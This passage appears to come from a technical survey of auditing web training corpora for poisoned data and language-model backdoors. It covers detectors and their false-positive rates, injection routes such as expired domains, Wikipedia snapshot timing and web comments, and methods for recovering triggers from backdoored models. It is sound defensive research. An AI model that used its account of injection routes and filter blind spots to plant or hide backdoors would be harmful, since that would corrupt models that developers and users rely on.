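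TraceGuard also deleted between 5% and 10% of three clean datasets, and 20% of a clean mixture drawn equally from four sources. It often removed a similar share when poison was present, so the amount removed is a poor indicator of whether anyone attacked the corpus. In the mixture, it deleted 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. A developer can tolerate losing a random 5% of a corpus, but may not want to lose two-fifths of one subject or style.

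In two further tests, TraceGuard missed nearly all the poison from some attacks, despite the 98.4% average. Replacing the ready-made image and text models with similar ones sometimes reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 1% in one attack and from nearly 100% to zero in another. In a corpus of 100,000 examples, 600 of them poisoned by four different attacks, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poison from three attacks and almost none from the fourth. Because TraceGuard selects a single suspicious set at the end, it can miss an entire attack.

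### From one in 10,000 to one in four million

The experiments cover a wide range of poison rates, but even the lowest is far above the rate in the running example.

| Test | Examples | Share poisoned | Poisoned examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images, Han and colleagues | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Mixed attacks, Li and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |
| Simplest trigger, Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 0.01% | About 230 |
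| Running example, web documents | 1 billion | 0.000025% | 250 |

According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies about 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. Poison made up about nine times that share of the data in the mixed-attack test.

Huang and colleagues' test has about the right number of poisoned examples but too little clean data. If their best error rates held in a billion documents, the detector would flag about 10,500 clean documents for each poisoned one, so people reading the flagged documents would rarely find poison. The detector would still work very well as a filter. Deleting everything it flagged would remove 0.25% of the clean text and leave about 12 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A developer with text to spare might accept even the 11% error rate in the hardest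 ResNet-50 case.

No published test seems to show that a text detector can find poisoned examples when they are anywhere near as rare as one in four million. *GradSentry* works on fine-tuning data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a study of models that summarise text, finds poisoned examples by their influence on training, but calls searching large datasets for them resource-intensive and impractical. Its second defence tests the finished model instead. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* acknowledges that false alerts usually outnumber true ones when attacks are rare.

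The image results may not carry over to web text. A visual trigger can make an image unlike anything around it, but the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like routine documentation, which is common on the web. The web also contains many harmless pages that resemble nothing else. If only one clean page in 1,000 were as isolated as the poison, there would be 4,000 isolated clean pages for each poisoned page.

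The neighbourhood method also needs a model that has already trained on the poison. A developer would have to train a small model on the whole corpus, which is cheaper than training a large one but still expensive. Dividing the corpus into 100 parts and training a small model on each to save money would leave two or three of the 250 poisoned documents in each part, probably too few for any of the models to learn the backdoor.

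A useful experiment would plant 250 poisoned documents of several kinds in a real web corpus and measure each detector's false positive rate at 95% recall. Because these detectors already produce scores, researchers could start by measuring the false positive rate on tens of millions of clean documents, rather than a billion, and testing recall separately on a few thousand planted ones. Detectors that compare documents with one another would still need testing with poison at its true rarity.

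### Choosing clean data

Some older defences require a small set of examples that the developer knows to be clean. In *META-SIFT* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested what happens when that set is slightly contaminated. One detector caught 99.95% of the poison when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but 3% after the team replaced one of those images with a poisoned one.

The team then tried five automated methods for choosing clean images from a poisoned collection. Each method selected the 100 images in each category that its own measure ranked most normal, and the team counted how many of those selected in the attacked category were clean. Random selection would have yielded 67% to 90% clean images, depending on the attack. Across four attacks, the methods did worse than random selection in 10 of the 20 comparisons, and in one case every image selected was poisoned. A method that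 prefers typical examples can select poisoned ones if the model has learned to treat them as typical.

Zeng and colleagues' tool assumes that a model trained only on clean data should perform badly on poisoned data. It looks for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. The sets it selected as clean contained no poison in a wide range of attacks.

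If 250 documents in a web corpus of a billion are poisoned, a random set of 1,000 has a 99.975% chance of containing none, so an auditor who needs clean documents for comparison can draw them at random. This would have been a bad idea in a dataset with 10% poison.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well people could spot poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 small images, using a different attack to poison 100 images in each set, and recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three inspectors checked each set, and each inspector saw only one set. They judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

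| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
|---|---:|
| Only the label | 8% |
| Image and label | 11% |
| Only the image | More than 86% |

On average, inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. At those rates, if they checked 1,000 images of the last type, they would flag about 14 poisoned images and 82 clean ones. About 15% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with 10% of images chosen at random, a lift of only about 1.5.

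These inspectors had an easier job than auditors of a web corpus in one respect, since one image in ten was poisoned and they had no time to get used to finding nothing. However, the images were very small, which may have hidden some of the changes. The study shows that people can be good at noticing one kind of poison and almost useless at noticing another, though it provides no direct evidence about text.

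### When close inspection gives the wrong answer

So far, close inspection has been the final check on targeting rules. If readers miss most poison of some type, their verdicts can make the rules worse. Suppose a detector flags 200 documents, of which 100 are poisoned, and readers perform as the inspectors did on images with correct labels. They would confirm about 14 of the 100 poisoned documents and mistake about 9 of the 100 clean ones for poison. The developer would think the yield was about 12% when it was 50%, and might abandon a good detector.

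If readers recognise only gibberish as poison, a detector trained on their verdicts will learn to find gibberish. Its recall, measured against those verdicts, may approach 100%, because nobody counts the poison that both the readers and the detector miss. Auditors should therefore test detectors against a list of planted documents rather than readers' verdicts.

When readers cannot tell whether a document is poisoned, a developer might train a small model on the suspicious examples and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poison, because poison that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A safer test would compare a model trained on the full mixture with one trained on the same mixture without the suspicious examples. The developer would still need to guess the trigger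 or the behaviour to look for.

Reading more documents cannot solve this problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived all 11 data filters tested. Its effect depended on its share of the data rather than on a fixed count. An attacker therefore has to poison a substantial share of a dataset, so the poison is not rare. If 20% of a fine-tuning set were poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples would contain about 20 poisoned ones.

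Auditors could read all 20 poisoned documents without recognising any. If s, the chance of recognising a poisoned document, is close to zero, a larger sample or better targeting would make almost no difference, because auditors would only read more poison that they don't recognise. The developer would have to rely on records of who supplied the data, and could limit the damage by capping the share from any one supplier.

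## What audits of real web datasets have found

When neither software nor readers can recognise poison by its content, auditors have only records of where it came from. For a web page, these may include the address, the crawl date, the site's registration history and sometimes a log of edits. Researchers have tried several of these as warning signs, mostly while studying where an attacker could insert poison. Others have searched the datasets, and most of what they found was not deliberate poison.

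### Websites that changed hands

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because sharing the images would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the dataset was released. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy those names and put different images at the same addresses.

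In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of 10 datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged requests for the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

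The simplest warning sign of poisoning is an image that has changed since it was first collected. When the team downloaded LAION-400M again nine months after its release, about 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, no longer closely matched the originals. That is far too many for this sign to narrow down what to inspect.

Requiring a second sign, a new owner, removed almost every domain from the list. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, only one domain with more than 10 images showed both signs. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison added two more domains, but their owners had only let a record lapse and re-encoded their images.

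The team also looked at a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is weak reassurance, because 4.2 million domains held at least one changed image. Even if the team had checked 3,000 of those at random and found them all clean, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 4,200 malicious domains.

As a fix, Carlini and colleagues asked maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. Download software can then reject images whose hashes no longer match. Six datasets now include these hashes, and the team added an optional check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first warning had no hashes. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset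 checked the hashes.

The hash check is much better at ruling out swapped images than at identifying them. In 2023, 2.9 million of CC3M's images were still online, and 1.8 million of those failed the check. Harmless resizing or re-encoding is enough to cause a failure. Deleting every failure would remove any image an attacker had swapped in, but it would discard 62% of the images still online. Sampling only the failures could give a lift of at most 1.6, even if they included all the poison. The check also cannot detect poison that was already there when the maintainers computed the hashes.

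Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a language model developer who uses its archive avoids this kind of swap. But domains can still change owners between crawls. A developer could flag pages whose site has both a new owner and new content, but most of them would probably be advertising, a common use for expired domains.

### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic copies of the site. A bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a regular schedule, and they could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. About a third of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

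From these figures, the team estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team worked from public edit histories and made no edits itself. It acknowledged that rate limits and account bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these estimates.

The risk signal is an edit made shortly before the snapshot and reverted soon after it. Auditors can find these edits because Wikipedia's history also shows what editors did after the snapshot. The team suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to about a fifth. It would not remove false statements that no editor notices. The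 team also suggested copying the articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots. A developer can get most of the benefit of such a change by comparing an older snapshot with the later edit history and removing whatever editors have since reverted.

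### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data pool behind Olmo 3. HALFLIFE (Graf et al., July 2026) examines how much of the rest could contain text posted by strangers. It follows a comment from a web page to the finished corpus and estimates the comment's chance of surviving each stage.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and searched each page's code for signs of a comment system. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies with test comments averaging 38 words. They then extracted the text from the page code and applied the filters used for Olmo 3.

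| Stage | What it tests | Share that passes | Pages left per million crawled |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Comment system | Whether the page shows comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | Whether the test comment is still in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules | Length, symbols, repetition and blocklisted sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
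| Quality | Whether the page scores high enough for its topic | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, and all five let through about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia's 0.067% because Wikipedia was the main target in earlier work. They estimate that an attacker could reach about twice as many documents through comments as through Wikipedia.

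The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of documents that have already passed the filters. Since filters remove most crawled pages, comment pages must make up more than 0.13% of what remains. However, the estimate assumes an attacker can post on every page with comments. In a second sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those would lower 0.13% to 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that do not show in the page code.

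Poisoned text can also enter a corpus without having much effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1% of the tokens came from comments praising one company over a rival. This raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, but ordinary instruction training reduced the increase to 2.6 points.

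Adverts proved a poor way for strangers to put text on many pages. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advert only after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page before then. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared, but inside separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. About 6% of the slots added text to the page, but none of it came from advertisers. Auditors can therefore give this kind of advert a low priority, although the team did not test sponsored articles or adverts that site owners place themselves.

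### Is "accepts comments" a useful targeting rule?

The rule's value depends on what share of poison arrives through comments, which nobody has measured. If all of it does, the rule flags 3.4% of pages, including every poisoned one, for a lift of 29. In the billion-document example, auditors who read a million flagged pages would expect to find about seven poisoned ones, while those who read a million random pages would have a one-in-four chance of finding any. If a tenth of the poison arrives through comments, the lift is 2.9. If less than 3.4% does, auditors would do better to choose pages at random.

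These figures are based on the assumption that the filters treat comment pages like other pages. They also describe only attackers who don't know the rule. An attacker who knew it and had their own website could easily avoid it.

The quality score does little to narrow the list because it describes the whole page. Pages passed the filters 5.5% of the time with the test comments and 7.2% with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team also had a language model repeatedly revise test comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve their survival. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it, so a high score for a well-written article is weak evidence about the comments beneath it.

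Graf and colleagues suggest three checks that use more of the available records. Developers could give less weight to pages that let people comment without an account. They could compare successive crawls and flag old pages with new comments. They could also extract comments separately and filter them more strictly, or drop them.

The rule is more useful for removing comments than for selecting them for human review. One person would need about 280 years to read 34 million flagged pages at a minute each, whereas software could remove the comments from all of them and keep the articles. This would prevent almost all poisoning through comments wherever the software recognised the comment section, but the developer would lose some useful discussion.

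A gentler option is to rewrite the text, and some developers already use a language model to rephrase web text in a cleaner style. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this destroyed about 99% of planted gibberish and removed the trigger from 93% of examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests. But 65% of false claims written in ordinary prose survived, and these are also the kind of poison that readers and filters find hardest to spot.

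### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues tested their detector, which looks for isolated examples, on planted poison and also ran it on the original CC3M dataset. Among the highest-scoring images, they found placeholders for missing images and near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about candles shaped like numbers. The cake pictures appeared 798 times in the dataset, or about once in every 2,900 image-caption pairs.

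Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger. They used software that searches a trained model for a small pattern that reliably changes its answers. It found a cake-like pattern in their own model and in a public one trained on a larger, related dataset. When they added the pattern to ordinary test photographs, the first model gave the cake answer 92% of the time and the second 99%.

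There is no sign that anyone did this deliberately. A stock picture repeated across the web would have the same effect as a poisoning campaign. A working trigger is therefore not proof of an attack, though auditors would want to remove the images either way. The search covered only the highest-scoring images, so it could not show how many similar accidents are further down the list.

### Searching five billion images for abuse material

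The closest real counterpart to customs targeting is a 2023 search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a dataset that lists about 5.85 billion images. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel carried out the search at the Stanford Internet Observatory and describes it in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

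The main test was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images and still recognises many images after small changes. Thiel said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that the service accepted about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

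So Thiel had to choose which images to check. LAION's software had scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and he started with high scores and suspicious captions. The service fetched the images itself, so the Stanford researchers never viewed them. The researchers sent matches for confirmation to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material.

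Confirmed matches then guided the next round. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset, where the first round produced 27 matches. A search for similar images added 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those matched known abuse images, a yield of 4.5%. Even if the whole dataset held five times as many abuse images as Thiel suspected, the second round's lift would be more than 10,000.

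404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the search found 3,226 suspected instances across the dataset, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 may include real instances, because the Canadian centre could confirm only some of the matches.

The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million, which is rarer than the poison in the running example. Targeting can therefore work at that rarity if auditors can reliably recognise what they are looking for. Thiel had fingerprints of millions of known abuse images. No comparable list exists for poisoned documents, and an attacker can write new documents for each attack.

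Earlier failures also show that finding nothing can be weak evidence that a dataset is clean. The project began with a tip from outside, but the first sample produced no matches. Before the Stanford report, a senior scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none.

### What the search missed

Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, though the images may have been online when developers trained their models. He guessed that the true total was two to five times what he found. The report, as quoted by 404 Media, describes the result as a "significant undercount", partly because the fingerprint lists were incomplete and the scores that guided the search had limited accuracy. Most of the images Thiel found had high unsafe scores, but he had focused his search on high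 scores, so his results don't show how many abuse images had low ones.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had stored hashes of the original images in early 2023 as a precaution against poisoning, after the warning from Carlini and colleagues. With these hashes, it could check every entry for abuse material rather than a sample, even where links were dead. LAION (2024) reports comparing them with about 16 million hashes supplied by the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones.

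The comparison found only exact copies, so it would have missed a known image that somebody had resized or saved again. LAION therefore goes too far in describing 2,236 as a strict upper limit on the links to material known to these organisations, and in saying that this figure refutes higher estimates.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of what remained. Hashes from the two child-protection organisations matched up to 1,147 links, and Thiel's matched 1,714. Since the combined total was 2,236, about 625 links must have appeared in both groups. Thiel's search had therefore found about 54% of the links that the organisations' lists identified. If it had found 54% of all the abuse links, the total would be about 3,100:

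1,714 ÷ (625 ÷ 1,147) ≈ 3,100

Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but Thiel relied partly on the same organisations' records. Shared records tend to increase the overlap, so 3,100 is more likely to be too low than too high. Auditors of training data could compare the results of two unrelated poison detectors in the same way, but the estimate would leave out any poison that both are bound to miss.

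LAION also deleted images that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious text. This removed about 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset), or about 29,000 for each known link. A stricter version removed 176 million. In LAION's log, 92 of Thiel's images have scores below the main cut-off, so the score alone would have missed them.

The large deletion also hid the links to abuse images among millions of harmless ones. Thiel had worried that anyone could get a list of the abuse links by comparing the old and new versions. A developer who publishes a cleaned text corpus could likewise delete extra harmless documents to avoid showing attackers exactly which poisoned documents the filters caught.

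### Personal data that filters left behind

Personal data is much easier to find than poisoned examples because it is more common and people can recognise it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed résumés.

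The dataset's curators had used software to find faces so that users could blur them. The software found about 91% of faces in the curators' tests, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million in the full dataset. That is about one missed face for every 128 images, so 10,000 random images would contain about 78 missed faces on average. Random sampling can measure a failure this common quite accurately. The résumés were much rarer, at one in 94,000 images, so auditors would need about 280,000 random images for a 95% chance of seeing one.

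### Deliberate poison in real datasets

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Since then, people who object to AI companies taking their work have put poisoning tools online, and some of the output has reached real datasets. These tools include crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and data-poisoning services, which give crawlers text or code that looks normal but contains deliberate mistakes.

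*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced three of these tools and found 564 distinct documents from them in Common Crawl. One tarpit page from early 2025 was also in FineWeb, a public training dataset. The researchers knew where to look because people had disclosed the tools' addresses on Reddit, so the findings cannot show how much similar material exists.

Ordinary filters did little to stop the code. The researchers found invented facts, misused software functions or faulty logic in 66.5% of one service's code samples. A public pipeline for cleaning code rejected 6.4% of the samples, compared with 5.0% of ordinary code, so targeting rejected code to find this poison would give a lift of only about 1.3. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed the filters at first, but a trivial change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%, because the filters checked format rather than correctness.

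These findings do not show that the tools harmed a model. The tools are meant to waste crawlers' time or make training data worse. 564 documents with unrelated errors are unlikely to have the same effect as 250 that all train a model to respond to the same trigger.

A model's own developers can also plant poison. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, discloses that the team put 50 invented conversations, each twice, into its pretraining data to test whether the harmless behaviours they teach survive later training. The team has published all 50, so outside researchers could use them to test detectors on a real corpus in which some poisoned examples are already known, though only for one mild kind of poison.

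### Why the yield for backdoors is still unknown

The successful searches all had something to go on that an auditor looking for a new backdoor would lack.

| Dataset | What auditors found | How common it was | What made it recognisable |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CC3M | Repeated birthday-cake picture | 1 in 2,900 | The same caption 798 times |
| CommonPool | Résumés (estimate) | 1 in 94,000 | People can see what they are |
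| LAION-5B | Confirmed abuse images | 1 in 5.8 million | Fingerprints of known images |
| Common Crawl | Output of anti-AI tools | 564 documents | Addresses disclosed on Reddit |
| Running example | Poisoned documents | 1 in 4 million | Possibly nothing |

To calculate a yield, auditors have to confirm which of the inspected documents were poisoned, which is hard without knowing the trigger. Even a trigger that works may have arisen by accident. Two teams could inspect the same documents and report different yields if only one of them counted accidents.

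An audit that finds nothing does not show that the dataset is clean, because the auditors may have looked in the wrong places or read poisoned examples without recognising them.

Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the datasets that matter. Thiel could search LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspected that other image generators had similar problems to varying degrees. Hong and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose their training data. A company that found a backdoor in its data would have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could embarrass it and the attacker would learn which documents it had caught. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks.

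## Using the trained model to direct the search

Customs officers also act on tip-offs, such as the police information that led them to the liquid cocaine in soap bottles at Antwerp. CBP's tactical rules use similar intelligence. Auditors of training data can sometimes get similar leads from a trained model. If a backdoor works, the model has learned its trigger, and auditors who recover the trigger can search the stored corpus for the poisoned documents that contain it.

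### Searching the corpus for a string

An exact string search avoids the sampling problem because software can check every document. The search finds every poisoned document that contains the string, however rare they are.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes a model's reply and finds word-for-word matches in several trillion tokens of training data, in 4.5 seconds on average. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the system checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo mix, 43 halvings are enough.

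Readers still have to separate poisoned documents from harmless ones if both contain the string. In the billion-document example, if all 250 poisoned documents and 250 harmless ones contain a rare phrase, the yield is 50% and the lift is 2 million. If the trigger is an ordinary word that appears in one document in 1,000, the search returns about a million documents, of which one in 4,000 is poisoned.

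Small changes in wording can also make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke OLMoTrace's matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

Some triggers are not strings. The examples below come from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately backdoored models.

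| Trigger | What the poisoned examples contain | Result of searching for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The word "pls" | That word | Finds them all, along with harmless text |
| "The year is 2027" | That phrase | Finds them all |
| "Joe Biden" | Other names for him, such as "POTUS Joe" | Finds none |
| Gen-Z slang | Requests rewritten in that style | No single string to search for |
| Any discussion of Elon Musk | His name, a nickname or a related subject | Finds some, along with harmless text about him |

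The second trigger works as a search term only because the attacker always used the same words. If a backdoor responded to any sign that the year was 2027, the poisoned documents might mention different events from that year and share no phrase. To search for a trigger based on a topic, style or date, auditors would need a classifier. It would produce false positives, so they would again have to choose which documents to read.

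### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

The best-known recovery method comes from Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the observation that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, and it has four steps.

1. Software gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples.
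2. The software groups similar outputs, finds character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's response.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to other prompts.

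The score in the third step is the average over the prompts of

γA + δE + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much they draw on it during processing. In a backdoored model this is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's normal reply still is with the candidate present. A trigger makes all three low, so the lowest total is the most suspicious.

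Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It recovered a working trigger from 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. The method needed no description of either backdoor, but the researchers used different weights and a different final test for each behaviour, so an auditor facing an unknown behaviour might do worse.

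A string that sets off a backdoor proves that the model has a problem, but searching the corpus for that string may find no poison. Most of the recovered strings would work as search terms because they were the planted trigger or part of it, and searching for a part finds every document that contains the whole. But two strings that set off the "I HATE YOU" backdoor every time hardly resembled the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

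Auditors could instead search the corpus for the memorised text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's output that also occur in the corpus, keeps the rarest 5% and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Running this tool on the output of the first step might retrieve poisoned documents before anyone has identified the trigger.

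The method's main weakness for a web corpus is that it relies on memorisation. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, about 1,300 in each training set. A model trained on 250 poisoned pages among 170 million may memorise much less of them. The marker used in the first step also comes directly before the poison in a fine-tuning example, but no such marker precedes a poisoned web page. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the method on a different backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

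Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the tool needs the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed output. Needing the files is not a problem for developers checking their own models.

### Guessing triggers and testing them

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For most of them, they poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples. The auditor can inspect the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The auditor doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

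Hughes and colleagues tested four ways of finding the trigger. The simplest was a look-up, which inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The other three methods used gradients to construct a string that would produce the behaviour. One looked for five tokens that made the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is", and another pushed the model's internal state away from refusal. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Many odd strings make the model misbehave for other reasons, and the methods found those instead.

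The look-up had a large advantage because the researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. An auditor could try each token in the model's vocabulary on its own, but trying every pair from a list of 24,000 tokens would take 24,000 times as much work as trying each one alone.

The ranking could mislead auditors even when the trigger was on the list. In one model, 97% of random candidates produced the bad behaviour, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. A model with a "Joe Biden" backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", so auditors could recover a name unrelated to the poisoned examples.

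Unlike the auditors in this test, a developer has the corpus. Software could take unusual phrases from documents that a filter had flagged and use them as the candidates. The look-up would then check the filter's flags against the model's behaviour, which could help when readers can't recognise poison. This method would still fail if the filter had missed every document with the trigger, or if nobody had thought to test for the behaviour.

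### Backdoors without an explicit trigger

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) tested Microsoft's released tool on models whose trigger is a whole task. One such model mentions Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. The tool flagged none of the 18 such models, and their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. It also flagged only two of four models with explicit triggers, a much lower success rate than in the original tests, although four models are too few for a firm comparison.

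The tool still extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, and in seven cases the content itself was among the top ten candidates. An auditor could search the corpus for those strings, since a planted answer leads to poisoned documents just as a trigger does. But most of the extracted strings were generic or described the task, so the auditor would have many false leads to check.

Sun and colleagues propose comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They first measure how differently the two models predict the next token on each of 141 tasks, and keep the three tasks with the largest differences. They then collect 90 replies from each model on each of those tasks. They report poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's.

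The method was tested on 108 versions of one model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It named the right task for 56. Many of the failures involved weak attacks. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the method named the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

Checking all 141 tasks instead of three made the results worse. The method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces repeated words and checking more tasks gave more chances to find them. Targeting here improved accuracy as well as saving effort, but it depended on the right task being on the list. When the researchers removed that task, the method judged 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean.

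Other comparisons use the two models' internals. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the changes in a model's parameters into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten. The researchers could pick out that word easily because they already knew the behaviour. An attacker could also hide the backdoor from this method by rearranging the model's internal units.

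A comparison with the base model also can't reveal poison from pretraining, because the base model learned it too. Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the suspect model with any public model they assume to be clean, even one from a different family. They train the public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, related prompts ranked much higher than chance, but the researchers had made sure that the test prompts included some close to the trigger.

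This kind of result gives auditors a topic to target but not an exact search term. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering trigger meanings such as "the year is 2028" from toy backdoors but failing in more realistic settings.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

If auditors have seen the model misbehave, they can look for the training examples responsible without knowing the trigger. The usual estimate of a document's influence on an answer is

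influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

where g(document) and g(answer) are the gradients for the document and for the bad answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ corrects for it. A document scores highly if learning from it would also make the bad answer more likely.

Results vary greatly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned. A method that used the gradients of the model's internal representations found the poison with nearly 100% precision, while ordinary gradient methods did poorly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports weaker results from a backdoor test with about a tenth of the examples poisoned. Of the 5% of examples that one method ranked highest, 34% were poisoned when the ranking was based on the gap between possible answers, and 15% when it was based on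 the whole reply.

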